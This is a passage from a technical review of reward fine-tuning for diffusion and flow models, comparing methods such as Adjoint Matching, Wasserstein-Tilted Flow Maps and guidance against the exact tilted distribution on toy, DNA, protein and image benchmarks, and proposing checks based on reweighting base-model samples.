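They first compare the exact optima for a standard Gaussian base distribution and a bell-shaped reward with a maximum of 1. When the reward peaks two standard deviations from the center, the average reward is 0.88 for the tilt and 0.95 for transport. At five standard deviations, the averages are 0.30 for the tilt and 0.55 for transport. Both penalties have a weight of 1/7, but they measure different things, so equal weights do not mean equal closeness to the base model. A lower α would raise the tilt's reward too.

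The image experiments use HPSv2, a learned score of human preference, as the reward. They measure variety as the average squared distance between images generated for the same class or prompt, using the image-similarity model DreamSim.

| Task and model | Sampling steps | HPSv2 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: base model | 250 | 0.218 | 0.841 |
| ImageNet: Adjoint Matching | 250 | 0.243 | 0.453 |
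| ImageNet: WTF | 250 | 0.330 | 0.460 |
| ImageNet: WTF | 1 | 0.319 | 0.482 |
| Text-to-image: base model | 50 | 0.274 | 0.281 |
| Text-to-image: Flow-GRPO | 50 | 0.303 | 0.250 |
| Text-to-image: Adjoint Matching | 50 | 0.357 | 0.210 |
| Text-to-image: WTF | 50 | 0.398 | 0.217 |
| Text-to-image: WTF | 4 | 0.401 | 0.250 |

WTF achieved higher reward than Adjoint Matching for about the same loss of variety. On ImageNet, both lost nearly half their variety. In the text-to-image test, WTF matched Adjoint Matching's best reward with 47 times less computation and Flow-GRPO's with 280 times less. These figures exclude the computation needed to produce the flow map. Quadrupling the reward weight raised HPSv2 by 0.023 and reduced variety by 0.022, so transport still involves a trade-off between reward and variety.

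Samples can also move far in practice. When Mammadov and colleagues started each model from the same noise, Adjoint Matching produced images close to the base model's, while WTF changed the composition and color and kept only the class.

WTF has none of the exact tilt's three guarantees. Samples can leave the base model's support, the odds between equally rewarded outputs can change, and there is no limit on how much more common an event can become. Mammadov and colleagues count some of this freedom as an advantage, because WTF can reach distributions that no tilt by the same reward can produce. But the result is no longer the base model conditioned on evidence, so a developer cannot reweight pictures from the base model to predict how often the tuned model will draw a watermark.

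## Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers rarely have the tilted distribution p* to compare an image model with, so they have tested the theory on small problems, where the base model generates points in one or two dimensions or very short sequences. In some of these tests they can calculate p* or draw exact samples from it. In others they know only the true reward, so they can measure reward over-optimization but not the distance from p*.

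### Noise schedules in one dimension

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues illustrate the initial-value bias with a flow model that generates single numbers. They fine-tuned it twice with a constant noise level and once with the memoryless schedule. In their plots, only the memoryless run matched the correct tilted distribution.

The plots don't include a measure of distance, so the size of any remaining error is unknown. A one-dimensional test also cannot show how the bias differs between directions in image data.

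### Iterative tilting on two Gaussians

Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, replace one strong tilt with N weak ones. In each round, they generate 1,000 samples from the current model, add fresh noise, and train the network to change its score by

(1/(Nα)) Cov(r, g | X_t)

where g is the usual training target for the score. DiffusionNFT uses the same kind of covariance. The formula needs only the value of the reward, not its gradient, and its error in each round shrinks in proportion to 1/N².

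Pachebat and colleagues use a base distribution that is an equal mixture of two round Gaussians in the plane, centered at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with variance 0.5 in each direction. The reward is four times the vertical coordinate, and α = 1. The exact tilt moves both centers up by 2 and changes nothing else. They conclude that their method recovers this target for every N they tried, but their measurements are hard to reconcile with that.

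| Number of rounds | Negative log-likelihood | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.48 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 6.94 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 7.23 | 2.16 |
| 200 | 6.34 | 1.59 |

A perfect model of the tilted distribution would have a negative log-likelihood of about 2.84 and no error in the mean. Against the same target, the untuned distribution would have a negative log-likelihood of 6.84. Its mean would be off by 2 vertically, a squared error of 2 when averaged over the two coordinates. Taken literally, the measurements therefore suggest that tuning achieved almost nothing.

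A likelier explanation is that the evaluation compared the tuned models with the base distribution by mistake. A perfectly tuned model would then also get 6.84 and 2. This would explain the squared errors above 2, which would otherwise mean that some models moved away from the reward. If the mistake happened and all the error is vertical, the tuned models moved up by 1.8 to 2.1, close to the correct 2. That would support the paper's conclusion, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell whether the mistake happened.

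The test is also too easy to show how many rounds the method needs. The reward is linear in the vertical coordinate, which is Gaussian and independent of the horizontal one, so the covariance formula is exact even for a single round. Going from 20 rounds to 200 raised the running time from about 1 minute to 11 without consistently improving either measurement. A curved reward would be a better test because one strong round and several weak ones would then produce different distributions.

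The two modes also have the same average reward, so the correct tilt leaves half of the samples in each, and a method that could not move probability between modes would still pass the test.

### The checkerboard

*Are we really tilting?*, by Dandapanthula and Boffi, contains a test that does require moving probability between modes. The base model is a small network trained to sample uniformly from the 18 filled squares of a checkerboard. The reward is a smooth bump with a height of 1:

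r(x) = exp(−|x − c|² / 4.5), with c = (0.5, 0.5)

The temperature α is 0.1, so the tilt strongly favors points near c. Dandapanthula and Boffi obtain exact samples from p* by rejection sampling, starting from points drawn uniformly from the filled squares. They compare these with the output of several guidance methods, using 5,000 samples for each. Best-of-n here selects from n runs of one-sample guidance. The total variance is the sum of the two coordinates' variances.

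| Method | Average reward | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| One-sample guidance | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Eight-sample guidance | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best-of-4 with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

One-sample guidance leaves more than four times the correct variance here, although the single-Gaussian theory predicts too little. This happens because many samples stay in distant squares, which raises the total variance even if guidance reduces the variance within each square. A single measure of variety can therefore fail to reveal over-concentration within modes when the sampler also puts the wrong proportion of samples in each mode.

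Using eight completions instead of one removes 27 percent of the shortfall in reward and 36 percent of the excess variance. Best-of-2 takes less computation and comes much closer to the exact values. Its average reward matches to three decimal places, but its variance is 14 percent too high, which is more than sampling error would explain. Best-of-4 without damping overshoots, with less than a quarter of the correct variance. Adding damping brings the variance within sampling error of the exact value but leaves the reward slightly too high.

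The close match in the last row depends on suitable values of both n and the damping strength. Comparison with the exact samples shows that best-of-4 needs damping here, but a developer who looked only at reward would prefer the undamped version, which scores higher. The comparison also covers only two summary statistics, and a sampler could match both while putting the wrong share of samples in each square. Some of the remaining difference may come from the base network, since the exact samples come from a perfect checkerboard and the guided ones from a learned approximation.

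A simpler test measures the share of samples in each mode directly. The base distribution is an equal mixture of Gaussians centered at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and α = 0.2. Under the exact tilt, 99.3 percent of samples are positive. With one-sample guidance, 50.2 percent were positive, as the theory predicts for a reward with no gradient.

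| Best-of-n | Positive samples: measured | Positive samples: predicted |
|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| n = 4 | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| n = 8 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| n = 16 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The best match to the tilt would be n = 7, with a predicted 99.2 percent of samples in the better mode. Larger values of n put too many samples there, and by n = 16 the worse mode has practically disappeared, though it would still receive 1 of every 150 samples under the tilt.

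Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested damping on two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures that break the assumptions behind its formula. In one mixture the Gaussians were stretched diagonally, in another they had weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and in a third they were off-center. In all three, one-sample guidance squeezed the samples together near the reward's peak, and damping restored much of the spread. The comparisons are plots without error measurements, so they are stronger evidence that the correction goes in the right direction than that it is accurate.

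These tests all evaluate guidance. They are relevant to fine-tuning methods that train on the same estimates, but provide little evidence about Adjoint Matching, whose fixed point has no plug-in error.

### Reweighting many samples

Another way to reach a known target is to generate many samples at once and correct their proportions. In *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, Mattar and Freedman (2026) give each sample a weight that changes during denoising. At intervals they copy samples with large weights and drop those with small ones.

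Their test uses two diffusion models whose outputs are two-dimensional Gaussians centered at (3, 3) and (3.5, 3.5). The scores have exact formulas, so there is no network error. One target favors points that are likely under the first model and unlikely under the second, and another favors points that are likely under only one of the two. With 100,000 samples per model, the resulting densities closely matched the exact ones.

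Mattar and Freedman then add a reward of −|x|, which favors points near the origin. The samples moved toward the nearer of the two modes, and moved further as the temperature fell. But they compare the samples with the target before tilting, so the test confirms only the direction of the change. The exact tilted distribution would be easy to compute in two dimensions.

The method should reach p* in this setting. Each sample follows the ODE of one model, and the algorithm predicts the sample's endpoint by continuing the same ODE. The predicted endpoint therefore stays the same throughout, and the reward terms added along the way sum to r(x)/α, which is the correct log-weight. In practice, the difficulty is that the method needs many samples when good outputs are rare under the base models, because a few samples then carry nearly all the weight.

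### DNA sequences with a known true reward

In the tests above, the sampler has access to the correct reward. In 2024, Uehara and colleagues ran an early test that used an imperfect learned reward for training, with the true reward also known. They generated eight-letter DNA sequences meant to bind strongly to a human transcription factor, a protein that controls gene activity. There are only 4⁸ = 65,536 eight-letter sequences, and laboratory measurements provide their true binding strength. They trained a network to predict this strength, used its predictions as the reward, and kept the true values for evaluation.

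The paper compared its method, ELEGANT, which learns both the control and the starting distribution, with four alternatives. One was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. The other three had no KL penalty: one trained every denoising step, one trained only the last fifth of the process, and one started training at a randomly chosen point in the process. ELEGANT and PPO used α = 0.01.

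| Method | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| No KL penalty, random part of the process | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| No KL penalty, last fifth only | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Guidance | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

Tuning without a penalty gave the highest measured reward, but its true reward was no better than that of guidance, which had a much lower measured reward. All 1,000 samples plotted from the unpenalized model were the same sequence. Training only part of the denoising process did not prevent the over-optimization. Adding a KL penalty lowered the measured reward by about 0.01 and raised the true reward by about 0.1.

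This is good evidence that staying close to the base model can limit the damage from a flawed reward, but weaker evidence for ELEGANT's particular features. The unpenalized version also lacks the learned starting distribution, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes. PPO lacks the learned starting distribution too and uses a different training algorithm, and either difference could explain its lower true reward.

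A higher true reward does not mean that a model is closer to p* either, because p* is tilted by the learned reward, including its errors. At such a low temperature, even an exact tilt could score poorly on the true reward. There are only 65,536 possible sequences, so one could estimate each sequence's base probability from many samples, calculate p* and measure how far each method was from it. Uehara and colleagues report rewards, diversity and a KL divergence instead.

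### Interpreting the reported KL

The reported KL divergence is the path KL, which compares whole sampling trajectories. The next table gives it for the DNA task at α = 0.005 and a protein task at α = 0.1. The protein task is to generate variants of green fluorescent protein, which are chains of 237 amino acids, and the reward is a network's prediction of how brightly they glow. Diversity is the average number of single-letter edits needed to turn one sample into another.

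| Task and method | Measured reward | Reported KL | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA: base model | 0.45 | 0 | 5.3 |
| DNA: guidance | 0.81 | 709 | 2.5 |
| DNA: PPO with KL penalty | 0.98 | 110 | 2.2 |
| DNA: ELEGANT | 0.98 | 82 | 2.5 |
| Protein: base model | 0.90 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Protein: guidance | 0.94 | 624 | 2.1 |
| Protein: PPO with KL penalty | 0.96 | 95 | 2.0 |
| Protein: ELEGANT | 0.98 | 32 | 2.2 |

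On both tasks, ELEGANT has the lowest KL among the tuned models and at least as much reward and diversity as the others. For the proteins, brightness is only predicted by a network, so the higher reward could partly reflect the network's errors. The base model's proteins differ by only 2.4 edits on average, so tuning can't reduce their diversity much.

The path KL of 82 counts changes in how the model reaches the finished DNA sequences as well as changes in how often it produces each one, and the first kind probably accounts for most of it. If the base model gave every sequence the same probability, a model that always produced one sequence would have an endpoint KL of log 65,536, or about 11.1. The base model is probably not uniform, but its high diversity suggests that it covers many sequences.

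These numbers do permit a partial check on training. Since p* scores at least as well as the base model on the objective J, it must satisfy

KL(p* || p_base) ≤ (average reward under p* − average reward under p_base) / α

For the proteins, if the normalized reward cannot exceed 1, the right side is at most 0.1/0.1 = 1. The optimal sampler's path KL equals its endpoint KL, so both would be at most 1, far below the reported path KL of 32. Uehara and colleagues' formula for the path KL omits a factor of one half from the control term, but correcting that could at most halve the reported value to 16.

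If training used rewards on the reported scale, the tuned protein model was far from the optimum of its training objective. It would do worse on that objective than the untuned model, because the reward rose by only 0.08 while the KL penalty was 1.6 (a path KL of 16 multiplied by α = 0.1). But Uehara and colleagues normalized the brightness scores, and a different scale during training would change this comparison.

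Even when the excess in path KL is large, the finished proteins could follow p* exactly, because all the excess could come from the paths that generated them. Their distribution could also be far from p*. Only comparing the finished samples with p* would distinguish these cases.

### Exact references for larger models

The small tests are good for identifying what causes errors, because researchers can change one part of a method and compare the result with the known correct answer. They are a poor guide to how large the errors will be in an image model. For example, eight-sample guidance closed about a quarter of the reward gap on the two-dimensional checkerboard, but it could help much less in an image model with thousands of coordinates.

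Some errors do not appear in small tests. For example, a plot of a one-dimensional model cannot show how much the capped loss in Adjoint Matching matters for image models. Learned image rewards can also have errors that a network trained on eight-letter sequences would not have.

The rejection method used for the checkerboard also gives exact samples from p* for any image model with a bounded reward, because it needs only the model's samples and their scores. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and α = 0.2, each accepted picture takes at most about 148 draws on average, so 1,000 exact samples would take at most about 148,000 draws. Comparing a tuned model's pictures with these samples would reveal errors in mode proportions and variety that the reward alone cannot. At α = 0.05, the limit rises to about 485 million draws per accepted picture, so the method is practical mainly for mild fine-tuning.

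## Experiments on image models: reward, diversity and forgetting

Published tests of large image models rarely compare a tuned model with samples from p*. Researchers instead measure the training reward, scores not used in training, the variety of images for each prompt and, more recently, the distance from the base model's images. Reward tuning reduced variety in most of these tests, but the amount differed widely, even between algorithms with the same theoretical optimum.

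### Adjoint Matching in 2024

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested Adjoint Matching on a text-to-image flow model that they had pretrained on licensed pictures. They used ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences, as the reward and multiplied it by a scale λ of 1,000, 2,500 or 12,500. The KL penalty had a weight of 1, so the temperature α in ImageReward's units was 1/λ, which ranged from 0.001 down to 0.00008.

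They evaluated each model on 1,000 test prompts. ClipScore measured how well the images matched the prompt, HPSv2 predicted human preference, and the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt measured diversity. Training did not use HPSv2, so a higher HPSv2 score suggests that the improvement doesn't come only from exploiting errors in ImageReward. The table gives the results for the deterministic ODE sampler.

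| Model | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 27.8 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 2,500 | 31.6 | 24.1 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

DRaFT-1, which passes the reward gradient through only the last denoising step, kept half of the base model's diversity, while Adjoint Matching at its strongest setting kept two thirds. Their scores on HPSv2, a measure of predicted human preference, differed by 0.1, which is less than the standard errors.

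The methods trained for roughly the same time but reached different rewards. DRaFT's balance between reward and diversity depends on when training stops, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also varied the number of DRaFT-1 updates and compared the results with Adjoint Matching at different values of λ. Adjoint Matching still gave the better trade-off.

### One optimum, different results

The same experiments included two older algorithms for the memoryless objective, also with λ = 12,500. The discrete adjoint method differentiates the objective through every simulated step, and the continuous adjoint method solves a backward equation for the full gradient. Both have the same optimum as Adjoint Matching.

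| Algorithm | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete adjoint | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Continuous adjoint | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint Matching | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At most one of these models can be sampling from p*. The most diverse one also has the HPSv2 score closest to the base model's, so it is probably diverse because training changed it little. A developer who compared only diversity would choose this model, even though it had learned the least.

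The results for different values of λ also suggest that training stopped short of the optimum. If two pictures' ImageReward scores differ by just 0.01, an exact tilt multiplies the odds between them by about 22,000 at λ = 1,000 and by about 10⁵⁴ at λ = 12,500. Yet diversity fell only from 43.1 to 37.2 between these two settings. The target at λ = 1,000 might already consist almost entirely of top-scoring pictures, which could still look different from one another, but incomplete training seems likelier given how far apart the three algorithms ended up.

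In a newer comparison of this kind, Shin and colleagues tested their Efficient Adjoint Matching against Adjoint Matching, which has the same exact optimum, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One of the rewards combined an aesthetic score with two predictors of human preferences, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. After training on it, Efficient Adjoint Matching scored 0.98 on ImageReward and Adjoint Matching scored 0.83, though neither run had used ImageReward as a reward. Efficient Adjoint Matching also had a higher aesthetic score, 6.56 compared with 6.21, but Adjoint Matching had a slightly higher PickScore.

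If both runs used the same temperature, their exact optima would have identical scores. Shin and colleagues note that the two objectives measure the control against different base drifts, which may change how training proceeds when the network has limited capacity. Their comparison does not include diversity, so it does not show whether the higher scores came with less variety.

Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo repeated the Adjoint Matching experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3, whose weights are public. They trained on 10,000 prompts with ImageReward as the reward and generated ten images for each of 100 test prompts. They used λ from 1 to 100 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 100 to 1,000 for Stable Diffusion 3. They found the same trade-off between quality scores and diversity as in the 2024 experiments.

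They also compared the ODE sampler with the noisy memoryless one, which should agree in theory. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ODE did better on ImageReward and HPSv2, and the noisy sampler did better on ClipScore. For Stable Diffusion 3, the noisy sampler gave most of the best trade-offs. A finite number of steps can also make the samplers disagree, so these differences alone do not show that training was incomplete. In the 2024 experiments, diversity differed between the samplers even for the untuned model, at 53.6 with the noisy sampler and 56.5 with the ODE.

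### What a KL penalty preserves

Zhu and colleagues compared their Centered Reward Distillation with several other methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The two tasks were GenEval, which checks the number, color and position of objects, and rendering text that a character-recognition program could read. To test for reward over-optimization, they also computed several preference scores on images generated from DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. They took some baseline results from the Flow-GRPO paper and reproduced others. Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) trains on re-noised samples with weights that depend on reward.

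| Model | GenEval: task score | GenEval: ImageReward | Text: task score | Text: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| AWM without guidance | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.97 | −0.64 |
| AWM with guidance | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.97 | −0.81 |
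| Centered Reward Distillation | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Flow-GRPO, trained with and without a KL penalty, gives the clearest evidence for the penalty. Both versions reached 0.95 on GenEval, but ImageReward fell to half the untuned model's score without the penalty and rose slightly above that score with it. The results for text were similar. A KL penalty can therefore protect general picture quality with little or no loss of task reward, even though Flow-GRPO's optimum is generally not p*.

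Centered Reward Distillation kept the preference scores near or above those of the untuned model, and on GenEval it was the only method that also raised the aesthetic score, from 5.39 to 5.44. Zhu and colleagues found that when the moving reference followed the tuned model too quickly, training sped up but the pictures degenerated into plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well with the character-recognition program. A stronger penalty for departing from the fixed reference generally made the pictures look better but slowed progress.

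The low scores for DiffusionNFT and for AWM without guidance are harder to interpret because classifier-free guidance greatly improves the base model. In the tests by Shin and colleagues, the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had an ImageReward of −0.58 without guidance and 0.65 with it. The untuned model's 0.87 in the table is closer to the guided score. If the prompts are comparable, a tuned model that scores 0.39 without guidance is worse than the guided base model but better than the unguided one.

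Zhu and colleagues attribute the low scores to reward hacking. Their pictures partly support this, since DiffusionNFT tended to produce uniform backgrounds or blurred areas around the text. But separating the damage done by tuning from the effect of missing guidance would require comparing each tuned model with the untuned model under the same guidance setting.

### Penalizing changes in the distribution

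All of these KL penalties act on the velocity or on individual sampling steps, so they can penalize a model for reaching the same images by a different sampling path. Passaro and colleagues argued in October 2026 that such a penalty therefore controls the final images only indirectly. The link between penalty and images is weaker still in methods that train on re-noised samples, because their ad hoc time weights mean the penalty no longer equals the path KL.

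Their method, Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), keeps the velocity penalty for stability and adds a second term to the reward:

r_eff(x) = r(x) + w m(x)

Here w is a weight, and m(x) measures how picture x affects the distance between the tuned and base distributions. In one version, m(x) is the average distance from x to the tuned model's other pictures minus the average distance from x to the base model's pictures. The first term discourages near-copies, and the second discourages pictures outside the region the base model covers. This version can measure distances in the model's compressed image space, without a separate network.

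Suppose pictures for a prompt come in two kinds, with a distance of 1 between the kinds and 0 within each. The base model produces them equally often, but the tuned model produces the first kind 90 percent of the time. Then m is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for the first kind and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the second. Training therefore raises the share of the second kind until the extra reward balances whatever made the first kind more common. If the tuned model matches the base model, m is zero for every picture, even if the base model produces one kind more often.

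A second version rewards each picture only for looking different from the others, as measured by DreamSim. It encourages an equal split between kinds of picture even if the base model produces one kind more often, so it can make the tuned model more varied than the base model. A third version compares the means and covariances of image features.

The ideal optimum is proportional to p_base(x) exp(r_eff(x)/α). This tilts the pretrained distribution by the effective reward r_eff, which depends on the tuned distribution, rather than by the task reward alone. If ordinary training had already reached p*, the extra term would move the model away from it. In practice, the term may bring the model closer to p* by counteracting a loss of variety that an exact tilt would not cause.

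Passaro and colleagues added DFR to Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM), which trains on re-noised samples and has a velocity penalty. They compared models at equal GenEval scores, using the first saved version of each model that reached a given score. The results below are for a score of 0.95. For each prompt, they generated 64 pictures with each model and measured drift as the Fréchet distance from 64 base-model pictures. This distance compares the means and covariances of features from Inception, an image-recognition network.

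| Model | Drift: GenEval prompts | Drift: DrawBench | Diversity: GenEval prompts | Diversity: DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 0.302 | 0.274 |
| Flow-GRPO | 114 | 126 | 0.155 | 0.189 |
| DiffusionNFT | 144 | 159 | 0.109 | 0.143 |
| RAM, penalty weight 1 | 133 | 145 | 0.163 | 0.193 |
| RAM, penalty weight 3 | 113 | 122 | 0.184 | 0.214 |
| RAM with DFR, distance version | 111 | 121 | 0.200 | 0.224 |
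| RAM with DFR, DreamSim version | 115 | 122 | 0.218 | 0.233 |

DFR kept more diversity than RAM alone, with similar drift. At a GenEval score of 0.96, the DreamSim version had 29 percent more diversity than the only RAM setting to reach that score, and the distance version had 13 percent more. The version with the larger gain trains on DreamSim distances, although Passaro and colleagues evaluated it with a different part of the DreamSim network. DFR makes each training step 3 to 9 percent longer. Even the most diverse tuned model in the table lost 28 percent of the base model's diversity on GenEval prompts.

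The results for RAM alone show that the penalty weight can be a poor predictor of how training turns out. With a weight of 2, all three runs reached a GenEval score of 0.96. With a weight of 4, the average peaked at 0.94, as expected from a stronger penalty. But a weight of 1 also failed to reach 0.96 in every run. At an exact optimum, weakening the penalty cannot lower the average reward, so the failure at weight 1 must come from the training process.

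### Simple rewards on FLUX

Over-optimization is easier to see in guidance experiments because some of the rewards are so simple. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi steered FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model, using a flow map to sample possible completions at each step. They compared ordinary one-sample guidance with their damped version.

One reward was the average brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the average brightness elsewhere. For a prompt about a welder, ordinary guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder. Damped guidance also achieved a high reward but kept the welder.

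Another reward was the amount of blue in the picture minus the red and green. Ordinary guidance turned a scene of an artist among candles into a flat blue image with no artist or candles. With damping, the picture was still very blue, but the artist remained visible in warm candlelight. In a picture of a fox wearing a sweater, ordinary guidance washed out the orange fur, while damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue and left the fox orange.

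ImageReward led to similar failures. When a prompt asked for a split view of a miner above and below ground, ordinary guidance produced one dramatic scene, while damped guidance produced the split view. Dandapanthula and Boffi report that damping reduced reward hacking at least as well as guidance with eight completions, using an eighth of the computation per step.

Damping helped less when the reward required a particular kind of picture. In one test, a vision-language model judged whether a neon sign clearly read "ECLIPSE", and the reward was its log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Ordinary guidance exploited the judge. Damping raised the reward slightly, and choosing the best of several runs raised it much more, as the theory of distant modes predicts.

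These examples support the theory's prediction about the direction of the error, but they do not show that damped guidance samples from p*. With a strong brightness reward, an exact tilt might also favor pictures without a welder. Checking this would require knowing how often the base model leaves the welder out and how much brighter those pictures are.

### How much tuned models forget

A tuned model forgets if it loses abilities or knowledge that the reward gave no reason to change. Researchers can check for forgetting with prompts outside the training task, tests of unrelated abilities, scores not used in training, and comparisons with the base model's images. Each check can miss a loss that another would reveal.

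The DrawBench results of Passaro and colleagues come closest to directly measuring how tuning affects prompts outside the task. With a penalty weight of 2, RAM lost 44 percent of the base model's diversity on GenEval prompts and 24 percent on DrawBench. When the task was to render text, RAM with the same weight lost 50 percent on text prompts but only 11 percent on DrawBench. Tuning reduced diversity on other prompts too, though less than on prompts for the trained task. The difference between the tasks suggests that the loss on other prompts depends on what is rewarded.

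A model can also get worse at a particular skill while its average score rises. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, AWM without guidance raised the overall GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.91 but lowered the score for drawing objects in the right color from 0.81 to 0.77. The missing guidance may also explain this loss. Flow-GRPO scored higher than the untuned model in all six categories, and its position score rose from 0.24 to 0.99.

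The main comparison by Zhu and colleagues gives each model's score only for the task it was trained on. One could also test an unrelated ability by scoring the models tuned on GenEval on text rendering, and the models tuned on text rendering on GenEval. Both tests score pictures automatically, so this would require little beyond generating the pictures.

Passaro and colleagues exclude preference scores such as ImageReward from their measures of reward hacking because these scores can reveal a loss of quality but not a loss of variety. Each picture is scored separately, so a model that returned the same excellent picture every time would score well. In one comparison, Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty scored higher on ImageReward than the base model. In the other, a Flow-GRPO model had only about half the base model's diversity on GenEval prompts. The two comparisons may have used different Flow-GRPO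 models, but a single model could show both results.

The Fréchet distance can reflect changes in both variety and content, but its absolute size is hard to interpret. With only 64 pictures in each set, sampling error keeps the distance well above zero even between two sets from the same model. A second set of 64 base-model pictures would show how much of a drift of 111 is sampling error. Without that baseline, the ranking of the models is more meaningful than the percentage differences between them.

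Shah and colleagues found that language models trained with a correct KL gradient also did better on science questions outside the training data, which suggests that how a developer implements the KL penalty can affect other abilities. The effect may differ in size for image models, because language models have exact output probabilities and no starting noise. The science questions also have one right answer, so they do not test variety.

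### Why these scores cannot identify the tilted distribution

Suppose that, for some prompt, an exact tilt produces three kinds of picture with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two kinds have equal rewards, and all three are equally distant from one another. A tuned model that produces them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has the same average reward and the same diversity, but it has reversed the odds between the first two kinds. An exact tilt keeps those odds as they were in the base model because the rewards are equal.

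The tilted distribution p* itself differs from the base model, because low-reward pictures become rarer, so drift from the base model doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model matches p* either. A model that drifts less than p* has changed too little or in the wrong way. Similarly, the correct diversity may be higher or lower than the base model's, depending on which pictures earn high rewards.

A better trade-off between reward and diversity is not evidence that fine-tuning has tilted the pretrained distribution. Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps achieved higher reward than Adjoint Matching at similar diversity, although their optimum moves images instead of reweighting them. A developer can use any of these measurements to test for conditioning only if they know its value under p*.

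### Reweighting the base model's pictures

For mild tuning, the developer can estimate these reference values from the base model's own pictures, using the same weighting that could predict how often a tuned model draws watermarks. The developer generates n pictures for one prompt and gives each picture x_i a weight w_i = exp(r(x_i)/α). The estimate of diversity under p* is the average distance between pairs of different pictures, with each pair weighted by w_i w_j. The method needs no new training, and the developer can reuse the same pictures for every tuned model and temperature.

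For a GenEval example, suppose for simplicity that the reward is 1 if a picture passes and 0 if it fails, and that the base model passes 63 percent of the time on a particular prompt. Raising this to 95 percent requires multiplying the odds of passing by 11, which corresponds to α ≈ 0.41. An exact tilt makes each passing picture only 1.5 times as likely and each failing picture about a seventh as likely. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.29.

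Passaro and colleagues already generate 64 base-model pictures per prompt. At this pass rate, about 40 of them would pass. After weighting, the effective sample size, (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², would be about 44. Comparing the weighted diversity with the tuned model's diversity would show how much of the loss necessarily follows from conditioning. The models in the earlier table lost between 28 and 64 percent of their diversity on GenEval prompts. An exact tilt would cause such large losses only if passing pictures were much more alike than the base model's pictures in general.

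Under an exact tilt by a pass-or-fail reward, no feature can also become more than 1/q times as common as it was in the base model, at any temperature, where q is the base model's pass rate. At a pass rate of 63 percent, the limit is 1.6. If 5 percent of the base model's pictures for a prompt had plain backgrounds and 30 percent of the tuned model's did, the tuned model could not be sampling from a tilt by this reward. This check is less informative on harder prompts. The base model passes only 24 percent of the position tests, which raises the limit to 4.2 and leaves about 15 passing pictures out of 64.

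Preference rewards allow less tuning before the weights become too uneven. If a prompt's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective sample size is about n exp(−s²/α²) for large n. With s = 0.5, it is 37 percent of n at α = 0.5 and 2 percent at α = 0.25. At α = 0.1, an effective sample size of one would require tens of billions of images. A developer could therefore check a training algorithm at a higher temperature α before using it at a lower one, although success at the higher temperature would not guarantee success at the lower.

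Some methods, such as Flow-GRPO, normalize rewards and have no single temperature. For these, the developer can choose the α that gives the weighted base-model pictures the same average reward as the tuned model's pictures. If the two sets still differ in diversity or content, the temperature cannot be the reason.

The base-model images must come from the same prior that the training objective uses. For Adjoint Matching, this means the noisy memoryless sampler with the same number of steps, and for Centered Reward Distillation's fixed anchor it means the model with guidance. Otherwise a difference between samplers could look like an effect of tuning.

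GRAFT, the method from *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, is another source of reference samples, because the images it accepts follow a known tilt. A developer could hold some of them out of training and compare them with the tuned model's output. If the two sets differed by more than sampling error, the network would have failed to learn its target. Unlike the other tests, this one does not require calculating weights.

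### Checking features within reward levels

For a second test, a developer can choose a feature that the reward does not measure, such as whether a dog faces left, and compare its frequency in tuned and base pictures with the same prompt and reward. An exact tilt preserves proportions among pictures with equal rewards, so the frequencies should match at any temperature.

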